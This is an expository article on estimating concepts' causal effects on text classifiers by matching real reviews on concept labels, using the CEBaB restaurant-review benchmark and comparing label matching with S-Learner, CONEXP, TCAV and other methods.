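# Matching real examples on their concept labels as a substitute for counterfactuals

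## What is a concept's effect on a model, and why does measuring it call for counterfactuals?

Concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's behaviour in terms people already use. Most explanation methods identify which words or pixels affected a model's output. Concept-based methods measure how much the output depends on a concept, which is a property such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, the gender of a job applicant or the presence of a car in a photograph. A concept's recorded value for one example (food: positive, say) is called a concept label. Ideally, researchers would measure a concept's influence by comparing two inputs that differ only in that concept. The second input seldom exists, so they often substitute another real example with the labels the missing input would have had. How good a substitute it is depends on how the concept's effect is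 defined.

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) introduces a benchmark for explanation methods with a toy example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," which gets four stars out of five. If the lobster is terrible but the decor and waiter stay the same, the review gets two stars. The effect of food on the human rating is therefore minus two stars. The effect of food on a sentiment classifier (the explained model) is the change in its output between the same two texts. The two effects can differ, even if the classifier also predicts four stars for the original review.

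### Why comparing two groups of reviews misleads

The cheapest approach needs no altered review. One averages the model's outputs over all real reviews that complain about the food, averages them again over all reviews that praise it, and subtracts:

$$\frac{1}{|D^{C=c'}|}\sum_{x\in D^{C=c'}} N(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^{C=c}|}\sum_{x\in D^{C=c}} N(x)$$

Here $N$ is the model being explained, $N(x)$ is its vector of output probabilities for text $x$, and $D^{C=c}$ is the set of reviews in which concept $C$ has the value $c$. The difference between the averages can mislead because concepts occur together. If restaurants with bad food also tend to have rude waiters, reviews that criticize the food will criticize the service more often too, and the difference will combine the effects of both.

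*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) showed that a concept can correlate strongly with a model's output without affecting it. Each picture in its dataset contained one red or green bar, and a network had to classify the bar as horizontal or vertical. In the biased version of the dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The researchers controlled how the pictures were generated, so they could recolour a bar while keeping its position and width the same. The trained network gave the same prediction either way, so the effect of colour was zero. Comparing the network's average outputs for red and green bars would give a different result. With equally many bars of each orientation, 90% of the green bars are vertical but only 10% of the red ones are, so an accurate network's average output for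 "vertical" differs by 0.8 between the colours, entirely because of the dataset's composition. TCAV, an established method that looks for a concept's direction in a network's internal representations, had a similar problem. It gave colour an importance of 1.0 in the biased dataset and zero in a balanced one.

A group comparison is also poorly suited to questions about one review, because it gives the same number for every text in which the food was good. The lobster review describes a rude waiter, and a model may well respond differently to bad food when the service is bad too.

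### The average effect and the individual effect

Goyal and colleagues defined the effect by intervention instead of selection. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(C=c)$ means that someone sets $C$ to $c$ and lets the rest of the process run; conditioning on $C=c$ merely picks out the cases where $C$ happened to have that value. The average concept effect (CaCE, for causal concept effect) of moving a concept from $c$ to $c'$ is

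$$\mathrm{CaCE}_N(C,c,c') = \mathbb{E}\left[N(X)\mid do(C=c')\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[N(X)\mid do(C=c)\right]$$

Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the model's output as the outcome. It rests on the assumption, stated by Goyal and colleagues, that one concept can be changed while the others stay the same. This assumption fails for mutually exclusive concepts.

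An average can hide a good deal. If worse food lowered the output for half of all reviews and raised it by as much for the other half, the average effect would be zero although food mattered every time. Abraham and colleagues therefore build their benchmark on the individual concept effect (ICaCE), arguing that the practical question is why a model produced its output for an actual input. Write $x_u^{C=c}$ for the query text, the review that arose from one particular situation $u$ in which $C$ had the value $c$. Then

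$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_N(x_u^{C=c},c') = \mathbb{E}\left[N(X)\mid do(C=c',\,U=u)\right]-N(x_u^{C=c})$$

We can compute the second term by running the model on the review, so the only difficulty is the first term, which requires a text from the same situation with one thing changed.

### Where a review comes from

The meaning of "the same situation" depends on how we assume a review comes about. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) describes this process with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An experience $U$, such as an evening at a restaurant, determines the concepts $C_1,\dots,C_k$, such as good food and a rude waiter. The concepts and a separate variable $V$, the writing process, shape the text $X$, and the text alone determines the model's output.

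$$U \rightarrow (C_1,\dots,C_k) \rightarrow X \leftarrow V,\qquad X \rightarrow N(X)$$

There is no arrow directly from $U$ to $X$, so the evening affects the review only through the listed concepts. Everything else about the text, including its length, vocabulary and tone, comes from $V$. This is a strong simplification, because a review may also complain about something outside the listed concepts, such as the parking. But it lets us define the missing text precisely. The counterfactual $x_{u,v}^{C_i\leftarrow c'}$ is what the same diner would have written about the same evening, in the same manner, had concept $C_i$ been $c'$.

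Papers differ slightly on how much has to stay fixed. The formula of Abraham and colleagues holds $U$ at $u$ but does not include $V$, so the expectation averages over ways of writing the altered review. Wu and colleagues also hold $V$ at $v$, as does *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with larger graphs in which some concepts influence others. In *LIBERTy*, "all else fixed" covers the background variables but not the other concepts. In its graph for job applications, for example, gender affects education, so changing gender may also change education. The four concepts in restaurant reviews do not influence one another, so intervening on food leaves service, ambiance and noise unchanged.

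Nobody ever observes the counterfactual text. Wu and colleagues treat this as a version of what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. In medicine, the outcome is missing, because a patient who took the drug cannot also have gone without it. Anyone with access to a language model can run it on any text as often as they like, but the counterfactual text itself is missing. The diner ate good lobster and wrote one review, and the review she would have written after bad lobster does not exist.

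Researchers can try to create the counterfactual. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, but they warn that such a model can learn the correlations it should remove, and draw a car when asked for a bicycle. For reviews, Wu and colleagues consider using either a version of the text edited by a person or a different real review with the right labels. The edited version aims to change one concept in the original text and leave everything else the same, so researchers have used it as the reference for judging other methods. Its drawback is the cost of paying people to write it.

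### CEBaB as the measuring instrument

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) contains thousands of edited restaurant reviews. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 original reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers then edited them to meet set goals, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing any opinion of the service, and were told to keep all other properties of the text the same. The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

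The concepts are four aspects of a meal: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each is labelled positive, negative, or unknown if the text expresses no view on it. Five crowdworkers labelled each text on each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. A label counts as settled when at least three of the five workers chose it. By that test, 99% of the edits ended up with the label the editor intended. Workers agreed less on the overall rating, with a majority choosing the same number of stars for 88% of the texts.

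The unit of measurement is the edit pair: two texts that descend from the same original review and differ in their label for exactly one aspect. Either member may be the original, and two edits of one original can also form a pair. The difference in the model's output across a pair is the empirical individual effect,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_N(x,\tilde{x}) = N(\tilde{x})-N(x)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited text. Averaging it over all pairs with the same change of the same concept gives the empirical CaCE. Pairs are plentiful for some changes and scarce for others. There are 1,316 in which the food differs between negative and unknown, and only 208 for the same difference in noise.

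Abraham and colleagues computed the average change in the human star ratings and in the ratings predicted by BERT, a small language model from Google that they had trained on the reviews. The figures below are for a move from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Edit pairs | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | 851 | +0.98 | +1.42 |
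| Ambiance | 947 | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | 1,145 | +0.72 | +0.75 |

They regard the two sets of effects as well aligned, and the order of the aspects is the same in both. But BERT's response to service is about 45% larger than that of the human raters. An explanation of BERT should reproduce the 1.42, even if a diner might find it unreasonable, because the model is what is being studied.

To make tests fair, *CEBaB* keeps each original review and its edits together in the training, development or test set. The models to be explained are trained on a reduced set of 1,755 texts, one per original, so that they cannot learn the effects by seeing a review alongside its edits. According to its datasheet, the dataset was built with no effort to cover cuisines or regions, and it is recommended only for scientific work on sentiment models and for assessing causal explanation methods.

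### The human edits are approximations too

Wu and colleagues rightly call the edited reviews "approximate counterfactuals". Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: recovering the background conditions behind the actual case (abduction), changing the variable of interest (action), and running the process again under the same conditions (prediction). A crowdworker who edits a stranger's review cannot carry out the abduction, because she was not at the restaurant and does not know how the reviewer writes when the lobster is bad. She makes a plausible revision, and another worker with the same goal would make a different one.

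Some revisions change much more than the target concept. The edit distances (the share of characters changed) peak near 0.28 and again near 0.77, so many edits replaced most of the text. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of pairs, one of which consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the same sentence with "loved" in place of "hated". The majority label for ambiance is negative in the first version and unknown in the second, so the pair formally counts as removing ambiance from the review. The rating rose from one star to five. The average for that change in label is 0.91 stars, and the other three stars probably did not come from ambiance. Human ratings are also inconsistent. In the copy of the dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face, a one-star complaint about a lost reservation rises to two stars after an editor adds that the dining area was too loud.

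Toker and colleagues make the strongest version of this criticism. They argue that because the edits in CEBaB do not come from an intervention in the process that produced the reviews, its reference effects approximate effects that nobody has observed, and a test against them measures how well a method imitates human editing. In their own benchmark, the language model GPT-4o writes every text from a list of concept values, a persona and a template. These inputs are all recorded and the generation has no randomness, so they can repeat the process exactly with one concept changed. The drawback is that no person wrote any of the texts.

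The objection seems right about what the edits are but somewhat too strong about their use. We can measure exactly how much a model's output changes between a review and its edited version. We are less certain how much of that change comes from the named concept, though for a short edit that swaps "excellent lobster" for "terrible lobster", nearly all of it does. The same can't be said of the Shorebreak pair. Errors measured against CEBaB therefore include some error from the edits themselves, so even a perfect method would not score zero.

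### Scoring an estimate

An explanation method $\mathcal{E}$ receives the query text and the proposed change of concept, without the edited version, and returns an estimate of the effect. Its ICaCE-Error is the average distance between those estimates and the effects measured on the edit pairs:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE\text{-}Error}(\mathcal{E})=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\tilde{x})\in D}\mathrm{Dist}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_N(x,\tilde{x}),\;\mathcal{E}_N(x,c')\right)$$

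Lower is better. Effects are vectors, with one entry per output class, and two vectors can disagree in direction, in size or in both. Abraham and colleagues accordingly report three distances. For a measured effect $a$ and an estimate $b$, they are

- L2, $\lVert a-b\rVert$, which responds to direction and size;
- cosine, $1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert}$, which responds to direction only;
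- norm difference, $\bigl|\lVert a\rVert-\lVert b\rVert\bigr|$, which responds to size only.

Suppose a three-class classifier gives the lobster review probabilities of 0.1 for negative, 0.4 for neutral and 0.5 for positive, and gives the edited version 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The measured effect is the change in these probabilities, (+0.4, 0, −0.4), which has a length of 0.57. One estimate of this effect might have the right direction but half the size, while another might have the right size but take the probability from neutral instead of positive.

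| Estimate | Vector | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the size | (+0.2, 0, −0.2) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Wrong class | (+0.4, −0.4, 0) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |

The half-size estimate does better than the wrong-class estimate on L2 and cosine distance but worse on norm difference, so the ranking of methods can depend on the choice of distance. Cosine distance runs from 0 for the same direction through 1 for unrelated directions to 2 for opposite ones, and Abraham and colleagues found that random guesses average about 1. L2 has no comparable fixed value that marks an uninformed estimate. An estimate of no change would score 0.57 here, the same as the wrong-class estimate, and where true effects are small, a method can get a low L2 by predicting almost no change. Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances, which here is 0.19 for the half-size estimate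 and 0.36 for the wrong-class one. The mean gives a single ranking but doesn't show whether a method erred in direction or in size.

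## How is a real example chosen to stand in for a counterfactual, and when is that valid?

A cheap way to estimate an effect without the edited text is to borrow a review that someone else wrote about a different meal, provided it has the concept labels that the missing text would have. Abraham and colleagues included this method in CEBaB as a baseline, and Wu and colleagues call the borrowed texts "metadata-sampled" counterfactuals. The borrowed text comes from a matching pool, a set of real examples whose labels are known or predicted. The procedure has five steps:

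1. Label the query text on every concept.
2. Change the target concept's label from $c$ to $c'$ and leave the other labels alone.
3. Find every example in the pool with exactly this combination of labels. Together they form one cell of the pool.
4. Draw one of them at random. This is the label-matched example, $x_m$.
5. Run the explained model on both texts and subtract:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_N(x,x_m)=N(x_m)-N(x)$$

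The first four steps don't involve the model being explained, so the same pair of texts can be used to explain any number of models. The fifth step needs only the model's outputs, so the method also works without access to its weights.

The lobster review is labeled positive for food, negative for service, positive for ambiance and unknown for noise. To estimate the effect of bad food, we need a review that is negative for food and has the same labels for service, ambiance and noise. The eight reviews below and the model's outputs for them are invented.

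| | Review | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lovely room, but cold soup and a waitress who ignored us. | − | − | + | unknown | 0.10 |
| B | Pretty patio. Dry chicken, slow service. | − | − | + | unknown | 0.20 |
| C | Burnt steak and a surly host. | − | − | unknown | unknown | 0.05 |
| D | Gorgeous view, awful fish, rude staff, deafening music. | − | − | + | − | 0.05 |
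| E | Bland pasta, but kind staff and a beautiful room. | − | + | + | unknown | 0.35 |
| F | Superb curry, and the staff could not have been nicer. | + | + | unknown | unknown | 0.95 |
| G | Delicious tapas, charming room, attentive waiters. | + | + | + | unknown | 0.95 |
| H | Great burgers, but nobody came to our table. | + | − | unknown | unknown | 0.50 |

Only A and B qualify, because C has no opinion of the ambiance, D complains about noise and E praises the staff. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the lobster review a 0.5 probability of being positive and its edited version 0.1, so the measured effect is −0.40. Drawing A gives 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, which happens to equal the measured effect, and B gives −0.30.

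### Whose labels define the match

The steps above derive the target combination from the query's own labels, which is how Wu and colleagues describe the method. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) describe it the same way in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, and predict the query's other three labels with classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa. *CEBaB* words the definition differently, as an original review with the same aspect labels as the edited text, again as predicted by classifiers.

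If all labels were correct, the two rules would always give the same cell, because the two texts in an edit pair differ in only one label. With predicted labels, they can give different cells. In "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," a classifier might miss that "excellent" applies to the decor and predict that ambiance is unknown. It might still label ambiance correctly in the edited version, "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter," where the praise for the decor is clearer. Matching on the query's labels would then give review C and an estimate of −0.45, while matching on the edited text's labels would give A or B.

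Someone who wants to explain a model's output has no edited text to label. If she had one, she would run the model on it instead of looking for a match. A benchmark score that relies on the edited text's labels may therefore be somewhat better than the score she would get in practice. The difference is probably small when the classifiers are accurate, because the two rules then nearly always agree.

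### CONEXP and S-Learner

Two other methods in *CEBaB* also use only labels and model outputs. CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, compares two groups as described at the start of the previous section. In the invented pool, the average output is 0.15 for reviews with bad food and 0.80 for reviews with good food, so CONEXP estimates the effect as −0.65, while the measured effect is −0.40. The excess comes largely from the service, because four of the five reviews that criticize the food also criticize the staff, compared with one of the three that praise the food. Such correlations are common in real reviews. Li, Culotta and Mattei say in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings* that these correlations are why it is hard to isolate what each aspect contributes to a rating.

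S-Learner fits a regression. Abraham and colleagues adapted it from a general method for estimating how a treatment's effect varies with people's characteristics. They trained a logistic regression $\mathcal{E}$ to predict the explained model's output from the labels of all the concepts. To estimate an effect, they use it to predict the output for the query's labels, predict again with the target label changed, and subtract:

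$$\mathcal{E}(c',w)-\mathcal{E}(c,w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the query's labels on the other concepts. The regression is fitted to the whole pool, so it can give an estimate even if no review has the required combination, and a single odd review has little influence on it. However, unless the researcher adds interaction terms, a logistic regression assumes that bad food shifts the log-odds of a positive prediction by the same amount whether the waiter was rude or kind. Label matching doesn't need this assumption, because it uses only reviews in which the waiter was rude.

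The methods also differ in how they use the query. S-Learner replaces both outputs with predictions, so it gives the same estimate for every review with the same labels. Label matching keeps the model's actual output $N(x)$ for the query, so its estimates can differ between reviews that share all four labels. CONEXP uses neither the query's output nor its other labels.

In their comparison of the methods, Abraham and colleagues credit S-Learner, but not their matching baseline, with controlling for confounding concepts (those that vary along with the target concept and also affect the output). This is hard to reconcile with the matching procedure, because holding the other three labels fixed is a standard way to control for those concepts, and Gat and colleagues describe the baseline that way.

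### Exact matching

Statisticians have long used this procedure, called exact matching. In a study of a drug that doctors did not assign at random, the researcher pairs each patient who took it with one who did not but has the same age group, sex and diagnosis. Gat and colleagues cite Elizabeth Stuart's 2010 review of matching methods for the general idea. For restaurant reviews, the target concept corresponds to the drug, the other labels to the patient's characteristics, and the model's output to the outcome.

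Exact matching works best with a few characteristics that each have a few values. Four concepts with three values each make 81 combinations, but ten would make 59,049, most of which would have no examples in a pool of ordinary size. The usual alternative in medicine is to match on the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given the patient's characteristics. Gat and colleagues tested a version for text that estimates the probability of the new concept value from the review. This seems a poor fit because reviewers state their opinion of the food, so an accurate classifier will return a probability near one or zero. The score will then mostly duplicate the food label and contain little information about the service.

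### When the average effect comes out right

Call the target concept $C$ and the combination of all other labels $W$. A random draw from the cell with labels $(c',w)$ has an expected output of $\mathbb{E}[N(X)\mid C=c',W=w]$. If every review in the population serves as a query, each combination $w$ comes up as often as it occurs in the population, so the average output of the matched examples tends towards the right-hand side of this equation:

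$$\mathbb{E}[N(X)\mid do(C=c')]=\sum_w P(W=w)\,\mathbb{E}[N(X)\mid C=c',W=w]$$

The left-hand side is the first of two terms in the average concept effect. The same equation for $c$ gives the second, which is subtracted from the first. Label matching therefore recovers the average effect whenever the equation holds and the averages on its right-hand side can be computed from the pool.

The equation holds if $W$ satisfies Judea Pearl's back-door criterion. As Gat and colleagues state it, $W$ must contain nothing that the target concept causes, and it must block every path between the concept and the output that begins with an arrow into the concept. In the graph for restaurant reviews, one such path runs from food back to the evening at the restaurant, on to the service, then to the text and the output. This path exists because an understaffed restaurant may have both a bad kitchen and slow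 waiters. Comparing only reviews with the same service label blocks it, because the service then no longer varies with the food. Similar paths run through ambiance and noise, so the matched review must have the same service, ambiance and noise labels.

An unlabelled cause of both the concept and the output leaves such a path open. Suppose that overpriced restaurants also tend to have worse food, and that reviewers complain about the bill. CEBaB has no label for price, so the cells with bad food would contain more complaints about bills, and the effect estimated for food would include the effect of those complaints. Coarse labels can cause a similar problem. "Negative" service covers both a slow waiter and one who shouts. If restaurants with bad food have more waiters who shout, matching on the service label removes only part of the confounding.

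Some of the available information must be left out of the matching. Gat and colleagues point out that this includes the reviewer's star rating, because all four concepts affect it. Among three-star reviews, one that complains about the food probably praises something else that makes up for it. Matching on stars would therefore create a link between food and the other concepts where there was none.

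A second requirement is that every cell needed for the queries contains at least one example. Gat and colleagues note that the set of valid matches can be empty, in which case the method returns nothing. Their pool was half of a set of 1,463 reviews, an average of nine for each of the 81 cells. Because some concepts tend to occur together, common combinations have many reviews and unusual ones may have none. If a researcher drops the queries that have no match, the average covers only the remaining reviews, which tend to have common combinations of opinions.

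The labels also have to be correct, because a mislabelled review ends up in the wrong cell and changes that cell's average. The pool has to come from the same population as the queries, because otherwise its reviews may differ from the missing texts in ways the labels do not record.

The average effect we estimate also depends on which texts we use as queries. If we match only reviews that praise the food, we get the average effect among such reviews, in which good service is probably overrepresented. To estimate the effect for the whole population, Gat and colleagues use every text as a query. They match each review that praises the food with one that criticizes it, and vice versa, and match each review that doesn't mention the food with one of each.

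### Why the individual effect remains uncertain

Meeting all these conditions does not make the estimate right for a particular review. Write $x^*$ for the missing counterfactual of the query $x$. The estimate then splits into two parts:

$$N(x_m)-N(x)=\bigl[N(x^*)-N(x)\bigr]+\bigl[N(x_m)-N(x^*)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the individual effect. The second is the error from using a review that another person wrote about another evening. Under the conditions above, this error averages to zero over the population, but it may still be large for the lobster review.

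Suppose a model lowers its probability of "positive" by 0.1 for long reviews, and half of all reviews are long, whatever their labels. A short query has a short counterfactual, but half of its possible matches are long, so its estimates are too low by 0.05 on average. For a long query, they are too high by 0.05 on average. These errors cancel in the average effect, but the estimates for each individual review are still biased. Gat and colleagues explain more generally that ignoring the writing process $V$ does not bias the average effect in a large sample, because $V$ is independent of the concepts, but the individual effect by definition requires $V$ to stay fixed. They add that in a small pool even the average can be inaccurate, because the long reviews may happen to fall in one group.

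More matches would solve the problem, at least in principle, if the individual effect is defined as an average over ways of writing the altered review, as in the formula of Abraham and colleagues. The evening affects the text only through the labelled concepts, so that average is the mean output of the cell, and enough draws from the cell would recover it. But the edited reviews that serve as the reference follow a stricter definition, which also holds the writing fixed. Against that reference, averaging over more matches removes the random variation from the choice of matches but leaves the gap between the cell's mean output and $N(x^*)$.

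### Concepts that the target concept causes

The first part of the back-door criterion rules out matching on anything the target concept causes. Matching on a mediator, a concept on the causal path between the target and the text, removes the part of the effect that passes through it. Gat and colleagues illustrate this with patients' descriptions of their symptoms, in which a cough can cause a sore throat. Keeping the sore throat the same isolates the model's response to the cough itself (the direct effect), whereas the total effect of a milder cough also includes the model's response to the resulting improvement in the throat.

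Suppose a milder cough lowers a model's predicted probability of infection by 0.20 directly and by another 0.10 because the patient's throat is less sore. A match with a milder cough and an equally sore throat would show a drop of only 0.20 instead of the full 0.30. Leaving the sore throat out of the labels on which the texts must agree fixes this. If no unlabelled factor confounds the relationship, the pool will then contain mild and severe sore throats in about the right proportions, since its texts come from real patients with a mild cough. Gat and colleagues doubt that a language model asked to write the counterfactuals would get these proportions right.

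The graph for CEBaB assumes that no aspect of a meal affects another, so it contains no mediators. This may be wrong for noise and ambiance, since a very loud dining room is rarely pleasant. If noise does affect ambiance, matching on the ambiance label gives only the direct effect of noise and misses the part of the total effect that passes through ambiance. The benchmark's edit pairs also keep the ambiance label fixed, so they miss the same part, and comparing the method's estimates against them would not reveal the omission.

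### The order-faithfulness theorem

For some purposes a method does not need to get the size of an effect right. Someone who checks a hiring model for bias may only want to know whether gender influences it more than experience does. Gat and colleagues define a property called order-faithfulness for this purpose. For a model with a single number as its output, an explanation method $S$ is order-faithful if its expected scores rank any two changes of concept in the same order as their true average effects:

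$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1,c_1,c_1')]>\mathbb{E}[S(C_2,c_2,c_2')]\iff\mathrm{CaCE}_N(C_1,c_1,c_1')>\mathrm{CaCE}_N(C_2,c_2,c_2')$$

They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every process that might have generated the data. They also prove that any non-causal method gets the order of two effects wrong for some model and some slightly modified version of the process.

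The first part follows almost directly from how Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual. It is a text for which the model's output equals its output for the true counterfactual plus an error with an expected value of zero. The errors average out over the data, so the expected score equals the average concept effect. If two scores equal the true effects, they are also in the same order as those effects.

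The second part needs a construction. A non-causal method, in their definition, is any function of the texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the target concept. Suppose it ranks $C_1$ correctly above $C_2$, and let $d$ be the difference between their true effects. Now add a hidden concept $C_0$ that determines $C_1$, so that in the observed data $C_0=0$ exactly when $C_1=c_1$. Then replace the model with

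$$N'(x)=N(x)+2d\cdot\mathbb{1}[C_1=c_1]-2d\cdot\mathbb{1}[C_0=0]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise. In the observed data the two added terms always cancel. The method therefore receives the same texts and outputs as before and gives the same ranking. An intervention changes $C_1$ without changing $C_0$, so the terms no longer cancel, and the effect of moving $C_1$ from $c_1$ to $c_1'$ falls by $2d$. It is now $d$ below the effect of $C_2$, and the ranking is wrong. (The published proof has the signs of the two added terms the other way round. By the paper's own definition of the effect, that would raise it by $2d$ and preserve the order, but swapping the signs repairs the proof.) The construction also gives the model direct access to the hidden concept, a simplification that Gat and colleagues acknowledge.

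Label matching satisfies the premise of the first part if the conditions for the average effect hold, because its errors then average to zero over the population. If they fail, the theorem gives no guarantee. The second part also applies to label matching when classifiers predict the other labels from the text, because the whole estimate is then a function of texts, outputs and target labels, which is how Gat and colleagues define a non-causal method. If the hidden concept is added, label matching returns the same ranking as before, which is now wrong. So the claim that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful is true only because the definition excludes the cases in which they fail. Whether a particular method meets the definition depends on the data and has to be argued separately.

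The guarantee also applies only to expected scores for average effects. A researcher with a small pool may get the order wrong by chance, and even a correct ranking over all reviews does not tell her which concept mattered most in the lobster review. But a method can violate the premise and still rank effects correctly if its bias is small compared with the differences between them. The average effects of food and noise on BERT's predictions differ by more than a star, so only a large bias could reverse their order, but a much smaller one could reverse service and ambiance, which differ by 0.15 stars.

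## How close did matched examples come to the measured effects on restaurant reviews?

When an edited version of the query review exists, we can measure how far off the matched review's estimate is, even though nobody can check on real reviews whether all the conditions for matching hold. Abraham and colleagues did this in 2022, when they introduced CEBaB. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the methods with one another and with guesswork.

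### Four classifiers and seven methods

Three of the four classifiers being explained started from pretrained language models: BERT, its retrained successor RoBERTa, and GPT-2. The fourth was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Each learned three versions of the task from the reduced set of 1,755 texts. The five-class version predicts the star rating. The three-class version merges one and two stars into "negative" and four and five stars into "positive", with three stars as "neutral", and the two-class version drops the three-star reviews. The classifiers' macro-F1 scores (a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect) were between 0.94 and 0.98 with two classes, but only 0.60 to 0.70 with five.

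The researchers trained every classifier five times from different random seeds. Each run produces a slightly different classifier with its own effects, so they measured the effects separately for each run and averaged the errors. For matching, the standard deviation of the error across runs is mostly 0.02 or less, so the training run makes little difference. This standard deviation does not measure how much the error varies from one review to the next.

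Label matching, CONEXP and S-Learner need only labels and outputs. The other four methods use the inside of the model or retrain it:

- TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a small step along the concept's direction in the model's internal representations.
- ConceptSHAP divides credit for the output among the concepts, according to how much each one adds when it joins different subsets of the others.
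- INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in the representation, deletes the direction that classifier relies on, and repeats this ten times. The estimate is the model's output after the deletion minus its output before.
- CausaLM trains a new version of the language model with an added objective that penalizes it for encoding the concept, and then compares the new version's output with the original's.

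The comparison was uneven because the methods used different information. Label matching and S-Learner use the query's predicted labels and the direction of the concept change. CONEXP uses only the change, and the other four use neither. INLP and CausaLM can only remove a concept, so they always estimate the effect of changing it to "unknown", even when the change being measured is a different one. If every edit pair in CEBaB counts in both directions, changes to "unknown" make up only about 30% of the total.

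TCAV has a related limitation, which probably explains much of why its cosine score is almost exactly 1 throughout. If a method gives the same estimate whether the food gets better or worse, its cosine distances for the two changes add up to 2 and average 1, because the two measured effects point in opposite directions. This happens however well the method detects that food matters.

### Was matching the best method?

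The scores for the five-class BERT classifier, which Abraham and colleagues treat as representative, are as follows. Lower is better.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
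| Difference of two random vectors | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that matching is "the best method at capturing both the direction and magnitude of the effects." Matching is clearly best on norm difference. INLP is ahead by 0.02 on cosine, but that gap is smaller than INLP's standard deviation of 0.03, so it is fair to call the two tied. However, S-Learner is ahead by 0.07 on L2, which combines direction and magnitude. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that S-Learner comes closest on L2 throughout the five-class task.

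The other models and tasks make the claim harder to defend as a general statement. Here are the scores of the two strongest methods in all twelve settings:

| Task | Model | L2: matching | L2: S-Learner | Cosine: matching | Cosine: S-Learner | Norm diff.: matching | Norm diff.: S-Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | BERT | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
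| | GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | LSTM | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Three classes | BERT | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| | LSTM | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Two classes | BERT | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
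| | RoBERTa | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| | LSTM | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Matching has the lowest norm difference of the seven methods, alone or tied, in 11 of the 12 settings, and is within 0.01 of the lowest in the other. It has the lowest L2 in only five settings, which are the four two-class models and three-class BERT. It never has the best cosine score alone, though it ties with S-Learner for the best three times. CONEXP, the plain comparison of two groups, has the best cosine score for all four two-class models. For the five-class LSTM, matching's L2 of 0.86 is worse than that of every other method except ConceptSHAP.

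It may seem odd that a method can do well on direction and on size but lose on the distance that combines them. The three distances are linked by an identity. For a measured effect $a$ and an estimate $b$ with cosine distance $d_{\cos}$,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\bigl(\lVert a\rVert-\lVert b\rVert\bigr)^2+2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\,d_{\cos}$$

The second term grows with the length of the estimate, so an error in direction adds more to L2 when the estimate is long. For example, two estimates might both have a cosine distance of 0.6 from a measured effect of length 1. The one with length 1 has a norm difference of zero and an L2 of 1.10, while the one with length 0.4 has a norm difference of 0.6 but an L2 of only 0.92. S-Learner's predictions are averages over many reviews, which tend to give shorter estimates than a single matched review does. This probably explains part of its lead on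 L2.

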